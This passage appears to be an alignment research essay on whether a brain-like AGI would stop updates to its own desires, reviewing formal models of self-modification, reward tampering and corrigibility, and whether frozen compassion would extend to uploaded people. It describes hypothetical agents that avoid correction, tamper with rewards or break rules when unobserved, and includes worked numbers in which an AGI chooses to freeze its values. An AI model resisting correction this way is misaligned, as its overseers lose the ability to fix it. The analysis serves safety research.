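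Byrnes concludes that an AGI would, as "a very strong default", want to prevent further updates to its desires. He calls the argument "real and important" but not airtight, because even an agent with desires about the distant future may have other desires that lead it to accept or seek certain changes.

Byrnes draws his evidence from people. They are often suspicious of changes to what they want, which is why the language has words like "brainwashing" and "indoctrination", and why radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. Yet people are also frequently happy to see their desires change over the decades, and they describe themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes mentions the cynical explanation that people approve of their new values because they judge them by those same values, and that they had no choice anyway. He thinks the example still shows that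 smart, ambitious and self-aware agents do not inevitably resist changes to their desires.

The cynic's point is stronger than Byrnes allows. Approval of a change after it has happened is no evidence against the fourth premise, because the campaigner would also approve of the drug once he had taken it. Useful evidence comes from people who foresee a change and welcome it beforehand. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not particularly like children now. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent, with the change in their goals as a necessary part of it. Under either explanation, their present desires favour the change, so the example is consistent with the fourth premise. It counts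 against the assumption that an agent's present desires will always oppose having new ones.

Bostrom also suggests that people seem relaxed about drifting values because they often do not know exactly what their final goals are and want their beliefs about them to improve. Someone who discovers at forty that they never really cared about money may have corrected a mistake about themselves without changing any final goal. A young brain-like AGI could be in a similar position, and might reasonably delay stopping its updates until it understood its desires better. Psychological studies of how people regard their past and future selves may show how common each of these attitudes is.

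In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Olle Häggström examines four criticisms of the framework, including the "messy case of human motivations". He judges the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thinks they justify some caution about the theory's predictions.

The human evidence may not carry over to much smarter agents. The commenter who gave the example of the smelly passage argues that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, but that an AGI far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would. He adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, looked for a stable set of motivations without an incentive to protect current goals and did not find one. If deliberate attempts to design such motivations failed, he argues, an AGI is unlikely to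 develop them by chance as it becomes more intelligent.

*AI prediction case study 5* discusses the same difficulty for another of Omohundro's predictions, that AIs will want to improve themselves. Many people do not want to improve themselves in his sense. Anyone who still expects AIs to want this must assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant part of humanity, or that people would also want to improve themselves if they became superintelligent. The commenter's argument about goal-keeping amounts to the second assumption.

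Greater intelligence would make some of the premises more secure. A smarter agent would be better at foreseeing how reward would change it and at finding ways to prevent this. People can do almost nothing to prevent such changes, so their acceptance of change is weak evidence about an agent that could. But intelligence alone does not determine what an agent wants. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and a wish to keep growing morally is a possible final goal. For the commenter's objection to succeed, such a wish must also be rare or be outweighed by the agent's other long-term aims. The institute's failure is some evidence that such a wish is hard to design, though nobody in that project was working with desires learned from humanlike rewards.

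The commenter himself sees some hope of keeping an AI correctable if it stays limited and unreflective in certain ways. That would be hard to arrange for an AGI that runs a company for years, because it would have to predict its own behavior to plan.

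## Formal models of agents that can alter their own reward or learning

Researchers have formalized Omohundro's verbal argument, partly to find out which kinds of agent it applies to. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved results about why agents gather resources, but discussed goal preservation only informally. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof that an agent will not modify its own utility function. However, Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains from doing so, which rules out by assumption any change the agent is indifferent to.

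### Three ways to score a changed future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption. At every step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it has now. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ (gamma), so one unit of utility k steps away counts for γᵏ now. If γ is 0.99, the highest discounted total it can expect is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

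As in the dispute over the timing problem, designers can score a future step with the agent's present utility function or with the one it will have at that step. They also have to decide whether the agent's forecasts take into account that it will act differently once it has been changed.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores future steps by its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if modifying itself would not change how it chooses. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account how modifying itself would change its actions.

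| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later utility function | Either its present or its changed self | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy easy utility |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Its present self | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Its changed self | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

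Suppose an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because it will then get the maximum score of 100 whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess afterwards, so it sees no difference and may or may not type the command. A realistic agent foresees that its changed self would have no reason to win. It judges the resulting losses by its current utility function, so it does not type the command.

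The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time, starting from an agent that chooses the best plan according to its first utility function. If it picked a successor that would do worse by that function in some situation that could arise, staying the same would have been a better choice, which contradicts the assumption that it chose the best plan. The second version therefore also chooses well by the first utility function, and so does every later version. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened.

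Everitt and colleagues also say that if a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also want to stop exploring, since exploration typically lowers expected utility. They offer both points as caveats, without proof, and their model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. A brain-like AGI would have to be modeled differently, because reward changes it whether or not it has chosen the change.

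### When the change comes from outside

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model of an agent that can alter its own reward function. The running example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants the agent to push diamonds into the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favors rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

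An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds give reward, and then collects both. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed this for programs that rewrite themselves.

Whether the redesigned agent avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own later behavior. If it foresees that a correction would make it gather diamonds later, it keeps away from the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past the user, who corrects it, and it then gathers diamonds as intended.

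Everitt and colleagues derive these incentives from causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. Such diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists. They therefore conclude that the forecasting agent *may* have an incentive to influence its reward function, and that any such incentive is to preserve it. They don't recommend one design for all purposes, because an agent that foresees changes to its reward function will protect it from accidents, while an agent that ignores them will let the user make corrections.

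The agent in the grid rates its plans with its current reward function, while a brain-like AGI of Byrnes's design rates them with its value function. The programmers' fixed reward function corresponds to the user, because it keeps correcting the value function. The agent that walks around the user thus corresponds to an AGI that avoids updates to its desires or switches them off.

### Where a brain-like AGI fits

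The AI researcher Abram Demski drew a similar contrast in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), using the example of a box that calculates utility. One kind of agent tries to predict the box's output, which means it can gain by tampering with the box. An observation-utility agent, described by Daniel Dewey in 2011, uses the current box to evaluate the futures it imagines and acts on the results. If it imagines a future in which somebody has rigged the box to display high numbers, those numbers don't raise that future's score.

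Byrnes places a brain-like AGI closer to the observation-utility agent, because its value function and innate circuitry rate plans much as that agent's utility function does. The AGI always judges plans by its current standards, but unlike in the observation-utility agent, reward keeps changing those standards slightly.

The agent has a reason to stop its reward learning only while further reward would change its desires. If its value function matched the reward function perfectly, the prediction error would be zero and the updates would do nothing.

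In the terms of the 2016 paper, a brain-like AGI would be hedonistic only if it had come to value reward above everything else. Whether it was ignorant or realistic would depend on its world model. A young AGI that did not yet represent its own learning would plan as though its desires would stay the same, so it would not resist updates to them. It could become realistic by learning more about itself, without any change to its design.

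The type of learning algorithm may matter too. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that the agent will always take the action it currently estimates to be best. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning agents may naturally ignore later changes to their reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally take such changes into account. A brain-like AGI would plan with its world model, which could come to include the agent's own later choices.

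The AGI can want to avoid losing a desire even if it has never lost one before. An agent in a video game can avoid a powerful enemy it has never fought, because it wants to win and predicts that the enemy would stop it. In the same way, an AGI that wants people to receive help can predict that they would receive less if it lost that desire, and rate that future as worse.

### Agents that treat their values as estimates

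Designers could also build an agent that tries to maximize the reward function the user *intends*. The agent cannot observe that function, so it treats what the user tells it as evidence. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the grid, if such an agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. Like the agent that gathers rocks, it foresees the correction, but it seeks the correction because this helps it maximize the intended reward function.

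Dewey's 2011 value learner is an early example. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, it assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them from experience. It evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would hold if that future came about. Such an agent might have an incentive to steer its experience so that it ends up with convenient values. Armstrong found that designers can fully solve this problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he grants that such agents may be too special a case.

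Direct learning has practical weaknesses. The designer has to specify how the user's words and actions relate to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the connection from its data. With a bad specification, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. It may also forcefully interrogate the user to get more information.

### An illustration of the choice to freeze or learn

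Suppose an AGI cares about human welfare and is deciding whether to stop its desire updates. The numbers here are illustrative. Judged by its present values, the outcome of continued learning is worth 100 if its care persists and 20 if its care fades. The AGI puts the chance of fading at 30%, so continued learning is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76. Stopping the updates would preserve its care but reduce its ability by a tenth, which makes that option worth 90. The AGI therefore stops the updates, and it would do the same for any chance of fading above 12.5%.

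Now suppose that the AGI also sees a 40% chance that its current understanding of welfare is wrong. Perhaps its early rewards taught it to treat welfare as whatever makes people report that they are satisfied. If its understanding is wrong, a freeze is worth only 40, while further learning would correct the error. The freeze is now worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, and continued learning is still worth 76, so the AGI keeps learning. With the other numbers unchanged, continued learning is worth more whenever the chance of an error is above 28%.

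This reversal requires an AGI that cares about welfare itself and regards its current idea of welfare as an estimate that could be wrong. An AGI that simply wants people to report satisfaction might agree that its programmers would call this goal a fault. But the figure of 40 comes from a standard it does not hold, so it would still value a freeze at 90, because it would go on getting what it wants.

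The agent would even count the repair as a loss, because afterwards it would no longer pursue reported satisfaction for its own sake. If it rates a repair at 20, the same as fading, and expects a 40% chance of one, continued learning is worth 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 20 = 53.6.

| Plan | No doubt about its grasp of welfare | 40% chance of a fault, cares about welfare itself | 40% chance of a fault, cares only about its present estimate |
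|---|---|---|---|
| Keep learning | 76 | 76 | 53.6 |
| Freeze | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The same doubt therefore affects the two AGIs' choices in opposite ways. Even for the one that cares about welfare itself, the case for learning depends on whether reward would correct the fault. Suppose the outcome is worth 40 if learning fails to correct the fault, the same as under the freeze. Learning is then the better choice only if it succeeds at least 58% of the time. It would fail if the reward function had the same fault, for example if it rewarded reports of satisfaction.

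The fault must also be one that only desire updates can correct. An AGI that wanted people to fare well, whatever that turned out to involve, might correct its idea of welfare by learning facts, which it could still do after freezing its desires. Or it might keep updating its desires for a while and freeze them later, in which case it would be deciding when to freeze them, not whether to.

The off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, has a similar structure. An AI that is trying to maximize a human's utility, but is unsure what that utility is, will accept a request to shut down because it is evidence that shutting down is best. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this does not always hold when the parties have only partial information. A larger difficulty is that the AI must already be trying to maximize a human's utility,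 and how to build such an AI is an open problem.

### A goal rebuilt to accept updates

Hudson tries to avoid that difficulty by starting from almost any goal and changing it so that the agent accepts updates. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and a tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere prevents such requests. The agent has a reason to detour to the button if designers forbid it to refuse requests, and a reason to trigger requests on purpose if they reward it for accepting them.

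Hudson's construction first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. It then replaces the agent's goal with maximizing only the reward for its next action. That reward is the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused updates, even when the agent accepts them, plus a small bonus for accepting. If the direct route is worth 10 to an agent that refuses updates, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1, then the direct route earns 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, while the detour earns 9 or 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any update requested.

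Hudson proved that the rebuilt goal does not reduce performance before an update request arrives, provided that the original goal does not include preserving itself for its own sake and that interfering with the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

So an agent can be competent without having a reason to protect its goals. Applying this to a brain-like AGI would be harder, because programmers would write its reward function but not the value function that determines its actions. Even if they calculated its rewards with Hudson's formula, it might learn desires about the distant future, which would give it a reason to protect those desires.

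### Imperfect reasoners

The realistic agent always finds the best plan. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose plans are only close to the best. They proved that if an agent's initial choice falls short of the best by at most ε (epsilon) in expected discounted utility, its modified self may fall short by as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ by step t, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. This loss can grow until the agent has lost all the utility it could have had.

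If γ is again 0.99, so that the most the agent can get is 100, and ε is 0.01, the possible loss reaches 1 after about 460 steps and the full 100 after about 920. This happens because discounting makes a disaster 920 steps away count for so little today that it fits within the agent's margin of error. An agent that is almost perfect by its own standard may therefore adopt a successor that will eventually lose all the reward available to it.

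Losses from mistaken knowledge don't compound in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which here is 2 out of 100, whether or not it can modify itself. Losses from wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor don't grow over time either.

The bound assumes that the error stays small in every possible history, including situations unlike any the agent has met. Reward learning does not guarantee this, so the bound does not show that freezing slightly wrong values would be fairly harmless.

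Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They assume that no human can correct the system. They leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. If errors build up over repeated edits, such an agent would have some reason to prefer one simple edit, such as setting its learning rate to zero, to a long series of delicate ones.

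An agent can also damage its ability to learn without wanting to stop learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that fits curves to data and switches to more flexible curves whenever this improves its score. With no limit on flexibility, the learner can end up with curves so flexible that it can no longer learn from its limited data how to predict new cases. They prove that an agent keeps general guarantees of learning if and only if there is a limit on the flexibility of all the models that its rule for changing itself could produce.

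Their theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source, but a brain-like AGI's experience would depend on its actions. The theorem also has little bearing on a deliberate freeze, because a learning rate of zero doesn't make any model more flexible. It is more relevant to programmers who leave learning on and expect the AGI to remain correctable for that reason. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent able to change how it updates, or which edits it accepts, can maintain its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective. Programmers who watched only its performance might not notice this.

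### Assumptions a brain-like AGI may not meet

The agent in the 2016 model knows what each edit will do to it. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A brain-like AGI would have to learn how reward changes its desires while reward was already changing them.

The model also lets the agent install any utility function without giving anything up. Real agents are more limited, but Everitt and colleagues argue that this exaggeration is harmless, because if an agent that could make any change refrains from the bad ones, an agent with fewer options will too. That argument does not apply when reward changes the agent's goals, because the agent must then act to keep them, and an agent that edits itself unreliably may fail. Failure is more likely with a selective freeze, which requires accurate edits to desires that the agent may be unable to read.

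The models require a separate utility function that assigns one number to each state or history of the world, and this may be their hardest requirement to meet. In Byrnes's account, the value function rates thoughts, which only partly describe a future. An AGI might think of stopping its updates as protecting the people it cares about, or as shutting out the programmers who could correct it. Its value function could rate these two thoughts very differently, although they describe the same plan. The AGI would then have no single answer to whether stopping is better than continuing to learn.

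A thought also depends on the world model that produces it. The 2019 paper considers a related case where the agent's reward depends on its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Its world model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed reward function may have an incentive to preserve its world model as well if it foresees such changes.

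A brain-like AGI's desires would likewise attach to concepts in its world model. The world model would keep learning during a freeze, so what the AGI wants could change even if every number in its value function stayed the same.

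## Whether frozen compassion would still apply to people

Suppose a brain-like AGI already cares about people when it stops updating its desires. Ten years later, its world model will have changed a great deal, and it will still care about people only if its new thoughts about them trigger the ratings it learned before the freeze. Human compassion regularly carries over to new circumstances in a similar way. People go on caring about friends who have moved abroad, and some care about strangers they will never meet. Byrnes's hypothesis about how the brain does this also involves a small freeze.

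### How the brain recognizes a person in thought

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes asks how innate brain circuits react to the thought that a friend is in pain. The cortex stores everything a person knows as unlabeled learned patterns, so the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern will come to represent that thought.

His answer begins with crude detectors in the human brainstem. He argues that they react to faces, voices, a human gait and certain kinds of touch, much as a mouse's brainstem reacts to the sight and smell of other mice. Any of these detectors switches on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). A learning circuit, or predictor, monitors the current thought and learns which thoughts occur when the flag is on. Once it has learned enough, the predictor can switch on the flag by itself,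 which is why someone who is alone can be moved by the thought of an absent friend.

If the predictor kept learning all the time, it would soon stop responding to thoughts of absent people, much as the liking for helping faded after its reward stopped. Each time someone thought of an absent friend, the detectors would detect nobody, and the update would pull the predictor's output toward zero. Byrnes proposes that the brain prevents this by setting the learning rate to zero unless the detectors are picking up an actual person. The rest of the time, the predictor still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't learn from their absence.

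The flag indicates only that the brain is thinking of a person. To infer what that person feels, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state when the flag comes on. Its model of feelings then settles on whatever fits the other person, and another predictor, trained on the brain's own pleasure and displeasure, reads out the result. Byrnes gives the example of a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One circuit makes her employee tense whenever she approaches, because conversations with her are stressful, but the circuit he has in mind responds to whether Zoe herself seems tense. This response takes a fraction of a second and does not require seeing things from her point of view.

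### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In Byrnes's model, a further circuit turns that reading into reward. If the brain classes the other person as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. The reverse is true if it classes them as an enemy. The effect is stronger when more seems to be at stake in the encounter.

*Social drives 1* (2025) names the resulting rewards. Sympathy Reward is the reward a person gets from believing that a friend feels good, or the punishment from believing that the friend feels bad. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about that person, for example during eye contact. A friend who looks pleased at that moment is usually pleased with the person they are looking at, so people learn to want others' approval. Byrnes traces pride and the wish to follow social norms to this reward. He would leave the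 enemy versions of these rewards out of an AGI.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) argues that Sympathy Reward would not be safe by itself, because a powerful AGI with only this reward would probably maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward would work against this, since it leads people to respect what others want and to take pride in doing so.

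Byrnes calls the detectors and predictors "rock-solid", but he describes the circuit that produces the two rewards as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. The animal evidence he cites is inconclusive. In a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed a trapped rat only when they felt friendly toward it. Byrnes concedes that the rats may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require them to read its feelings.

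Even in people, the system often makes mistakes. Byrnes counts indifference to slaves' suffering as a false negative, and serious concern for teddy bears' welfare as a false positive. Some false negatives are motivated, because Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to think about someone who is suffering, and people can stop that feeling by thinking about something else.

### Omega's offers

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes used a thought experiment to explain why compassion can extend to beings nobody has met. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. Pressing it would spare 100,000 people HIV, but a speck of dust would briefly annoy an alien too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse every day, and by day 10, pressing the button would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy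 aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

Byrnes compares this with an AGI in a laboratory whose reward depends only on its visible behavior. The AGI sometimes breaks rules without getting caught and gets rewarded, so it learns that breaking rules unseen is good. Over time it moves on to worse offenses. Both Byrnes and the AGI receive a series of increasingly antisocial offers with no outside penalty, but only the AGI's desires shift toward accepting them.

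Part of the explanation is that when Byrnes thinks about the dying aliens, his compassion produces negative reward, as real to him as stubbing his toe. But the aliens have no faces and talk by gurgling, so they would never have set off his innate detectors. In 2025 he therefore stressed that people learn what compassion responds to while others are present, and that this learning pauses while others are absent, so they do not unlearn it. He saw this as a case where halting some updates helped to keep an agent kind.

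In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stands by the account of the Omega case but writes that he was wrong to associate under-sculpting in general with kindness. The aliens are protected because the reward function responds to the right thing, his belief about whether they are happy. Under-sculpting by itself produces "things like phobias and risk aversion".

If the idea of a spider is enough to set off the alarm reaction, nothing in the brain corrects the predictor by reporting that garden spiders are harmless. The fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters, and removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. In the same way, an AGI could acquire a lasting dread of getting caught, and stopping updates would preserve that dread as well as any care for people. Byrnes points out that such an AGI would wait for a very good plan before turning on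 people.

The correction also shows a difference between human compassion and that of a frozen AGI. In humans, the predictor that helps trigger reward pauses, while desires keep changing. Byrnes's desire to spare the aliens lasts because each thought of harming them brings new negative reward. An AGI that had frozen its desires would not need this reward to keep them. But it would also form no new desires from the reward, so if its care became misdirected, sympathy could not lead it to better desires.

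A commenter doubted that everyone would refuse Omega, guessing that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes agreed; he uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, without claiming they are universal.

### When the concept stops fitting

Byrnes says the major danger of under-sculpting is concept extrapolation, which means applying a learned concept to cases unlike those it was learned from. People want an AGI to care about things like "human flourishing", which he describes as fuzzy bundles of associations that change as the agent learns. If programmers or the AGI itself fixed a strong desire for human flourishing, the AGI's concept of human flourishing would still keep changing.

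The associations may also conflict over a new case. Byrnes's example is whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. This might relieve their misery, which is one part of flourishing, but take away their community and convictions, which are other parts. An agent may never have had to decide which associations matter more before such a case comes up.

A person who faced this choice would imagine it from several angles and notice how each version felt. Philosophers do this systematically. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of defining knowledge as justified true belief, then testing the definition on odd cases and going back and forth between the theory and intuitive judgments. In Byrnes's account, the person's moral intuitions come largely from innate social drives, especially Sympathy and Approval Reward, which are still active while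 the person deliberates.

He thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". People use it for what they approve of, just as they call someone "firm" rather than "obstinate" when they approve of the trait. When they judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult all their moral reactions and say yes if it seems good, so the concept seems to them to extend well to new cases. An AGI without those reactions would have only the learned pattern to go on.

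Byrnes offers three guesses about what the AGI would do. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing until competitors overtook it. Or it might discard the old, confused concept and build better ones, which would start out with neutral value, leaving it indifferent to human welfare. In this last case, the old desire would be unchanged, but the AGI would no longer use the concept that desire was attached to.

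### Translating a goal into a new world model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal treatment of this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

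De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using the old utilities. A map gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find this map, the agent looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

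He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, φ matched each new end with the same old end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

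If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square instead, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. This is much less obviously correct. The right end translates well partly because the agent can see when it is there, whereas the squares in between all look alike. Innate face and voice detectors might similarly help the concept of a person translate, as long as people had faces and voices.

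De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same. A goal defined entirely by the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, but he rejects that option because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate a signal that stands in for it. A brain-like AGI would pose a harder problem than the corridor, because it would learn both its old and new world models from experience, and nobody could write either down.

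People disagree about how common severe ontological crises are. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as the clear human example. The computer scientist Wei Dai argued in 2012, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that losing one's faith is at most a mild crisis, because a world of people and matter differs little from a world of gods, people and matter. He considered a world made only of microscopic particles far stranger. Byrnes expects that an AGI could bring on a severe crisis just by thinking hard about philosophy, without any new technology.

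*Value generalisation 2* (2026) explains why learning more facts would not solve the problem. An AI can test its beliefs against the world and drop a concept such as "human" if another one predicts better, but no experiment can test whether it has extended a value correctly. So something in the AI's goals must keep playing the role of "human" even after the concept stops being useful for prediction.

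Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by giving an AGI a desire so precise that no later discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't dismiss this, but he knows of no suitable concept. Such a concept would have to stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help protect the world from other, dangerous AGIs.

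### Uploaded and altered people

Suppose some years after the freeze, people begin to upload themselves by having their brains scanned and run as software. The uploads talk, remember their lives and say they are the same people, but the AGI learned to care about people when all of them had bodies.

Much could depend on associations that nobody had reason to examine. Suppose two AGIs each value a person by adding one number for having a mind and another for having a living body. The first AGI uses 0.8 for the mind and 0.2 for the body, and the second uses 0.2 and 0.8. Both value every ordinary person at 1, so no test on ordinary people would tell them apart. But an upload has a mind and no living body, so the first AGI values it at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. If they had to choose between powering the computers of 1,000 uploads and heating the homes of 300 people with bodies, the first would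 compare 800 with 300 and power the computers, while the second would compare 200 with 300 and heat the homes.

An AGI that searched hard for plans its frozen desires rated highly might also find plans that those desires rated wrongly more often than chance would suggest. Experiments with trained AI systems have examined this weakness of fixed evaluators. The second AGI, for example, might favor keeping bodies alive without minds, since it would value each of them at 0.8.

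The outlook changes if the AGI also has humanlike social drives and freezes only its value function. The innate circuits then still react to its current thoughts, as they do in the salt-deprived rat. How they react to an upload depends on whether the freeze also covers the person predictor, which is not part of the value function. If Byrnes's account of compassion is right, the main possibilities are these:

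| What remains active after the freeze | Upload with a face and voice on a screen | Upload running silently on a server | Chatbot with a face and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No innate social reactions | Depends on the old concept of a person | Depends on the old concept of a person | Depends on the old concept of a person |
| Innate reactions, with the predictor fixed | Can trigger sympathy | Triggers sympathy only if the old predictor recognizes it | Can trigger sympathy |
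| Innate reactions, with the predictor still learning | Can trigger sympathy and train the predictor | More likely to trigger sympathy as the AGI meets other uploads on screens | Can trigger sympathy, which may spread to other chatbots |

If the AGI's reactions still worked, they would help it think about a case it had never met. It could imagine shutting down the server, register the upload's distress as bad, and reject the plan. It could do this repeatedly from different angles, roughly as a person does. In a person, repeated sympathy for uploads would grow into a lasting wish for them to fare well. But with its desire updates off, the AGI would form no new desire, and its sympathy would last only as long as the thought. As with the dislike of a foul-smelling passage, it could get rid of its own distress by helping the upload or by no longer thinking about it.

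The AGI could still record its conclusion as a fact, for example "when I considered uploads carefully, harming them seemed bad". This fact would guide its later plans only if, when it froze, it already wanted to act on its considered judgments. That might be one of the more useful desires for a frozen agent to have.

An AGI with frozen desires would also lose another way that people's concern expands. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, someone who has always thought of bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends and idols do. Approval Reward could likewise spread concern for uploads through a society, though it might be slow to start. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post about Approval Reward, argued that approval can sustain an existing norm but that some other motive must have started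 the norm. Byrnes accepted this as good pushback and proposed that social patterns first arise for non-social reasons and approval then reinforces them. The AGI might notice that others approve of kindness to uploads without coming to want to treat uploads kindly.

Living reactions can also make matters worse. Suppose some people alter their brains so that they are always blissful, whatever happens to them. Sympathy Reward would strongly encourage the AGI to do the same to everyone. Approval Reward would discourage this as long as people objected, but the altered people would not object and might adore the AGI for what it had done. Byrnes worries about this last possibility and argues both sides. The pessimistic argument is that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into admiring it. The optimistic argument is that pride can work without a real audience, since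 someone who wants to be worthy in the eyes of a cartoon character has no reason to brainwash the character. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

Freezing the person predictor and letting it keep learning both carry risks. If it keeps learning from faces and voices, the AGI may spend resources on chatbots that feel nothing. Byrnes regards Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the company's chatbot LaMDA as a real case of misplaced sympathy. If the predictor stops learning, it may never recognize a faceless upload as a person. Byrnes calls the general form of this problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If updates continue, new technology eventually leads to situations where the training signal no longer tracks what its designers intended, but if they stop, the earlier lessons eventually lose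 their original meaning.

Both options seem unacceptable to him, and he admits that he kept switching between them. If forced to choose, he tentatively says designers should mostly keep the updates running, since human societies already work that way. He adds that a capable AGI could use foresight to preserve the values most important to it. That would amount to a selective freeze by the AGI itself.

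### Whether culture could supply the missing judgment

Today's language models pose a problem for this argument because they can discuss the rights of uploaded people sensibly without a hypothalamus or an innate face detector. Byrnes associates this objection with the AI researcher Beren Millidge, and a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, probably by Millidge, develops it. The commenter says that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, already reasons in detail about unusual cases using moral intuitions "that come from somewhere". Their sources include human writing about morality and the constitution on which Anthropic trains its models. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* similarly judges that Claude 3 Opus generalized its values very successfully.

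According to the commenter, people also learn much of their morality from culture. Hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but some people now feel them strongly because they encountered the ideas often enough to absorb them. Innate instincts did little to help slaves, even though their suffering was in plain view. The commenter would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

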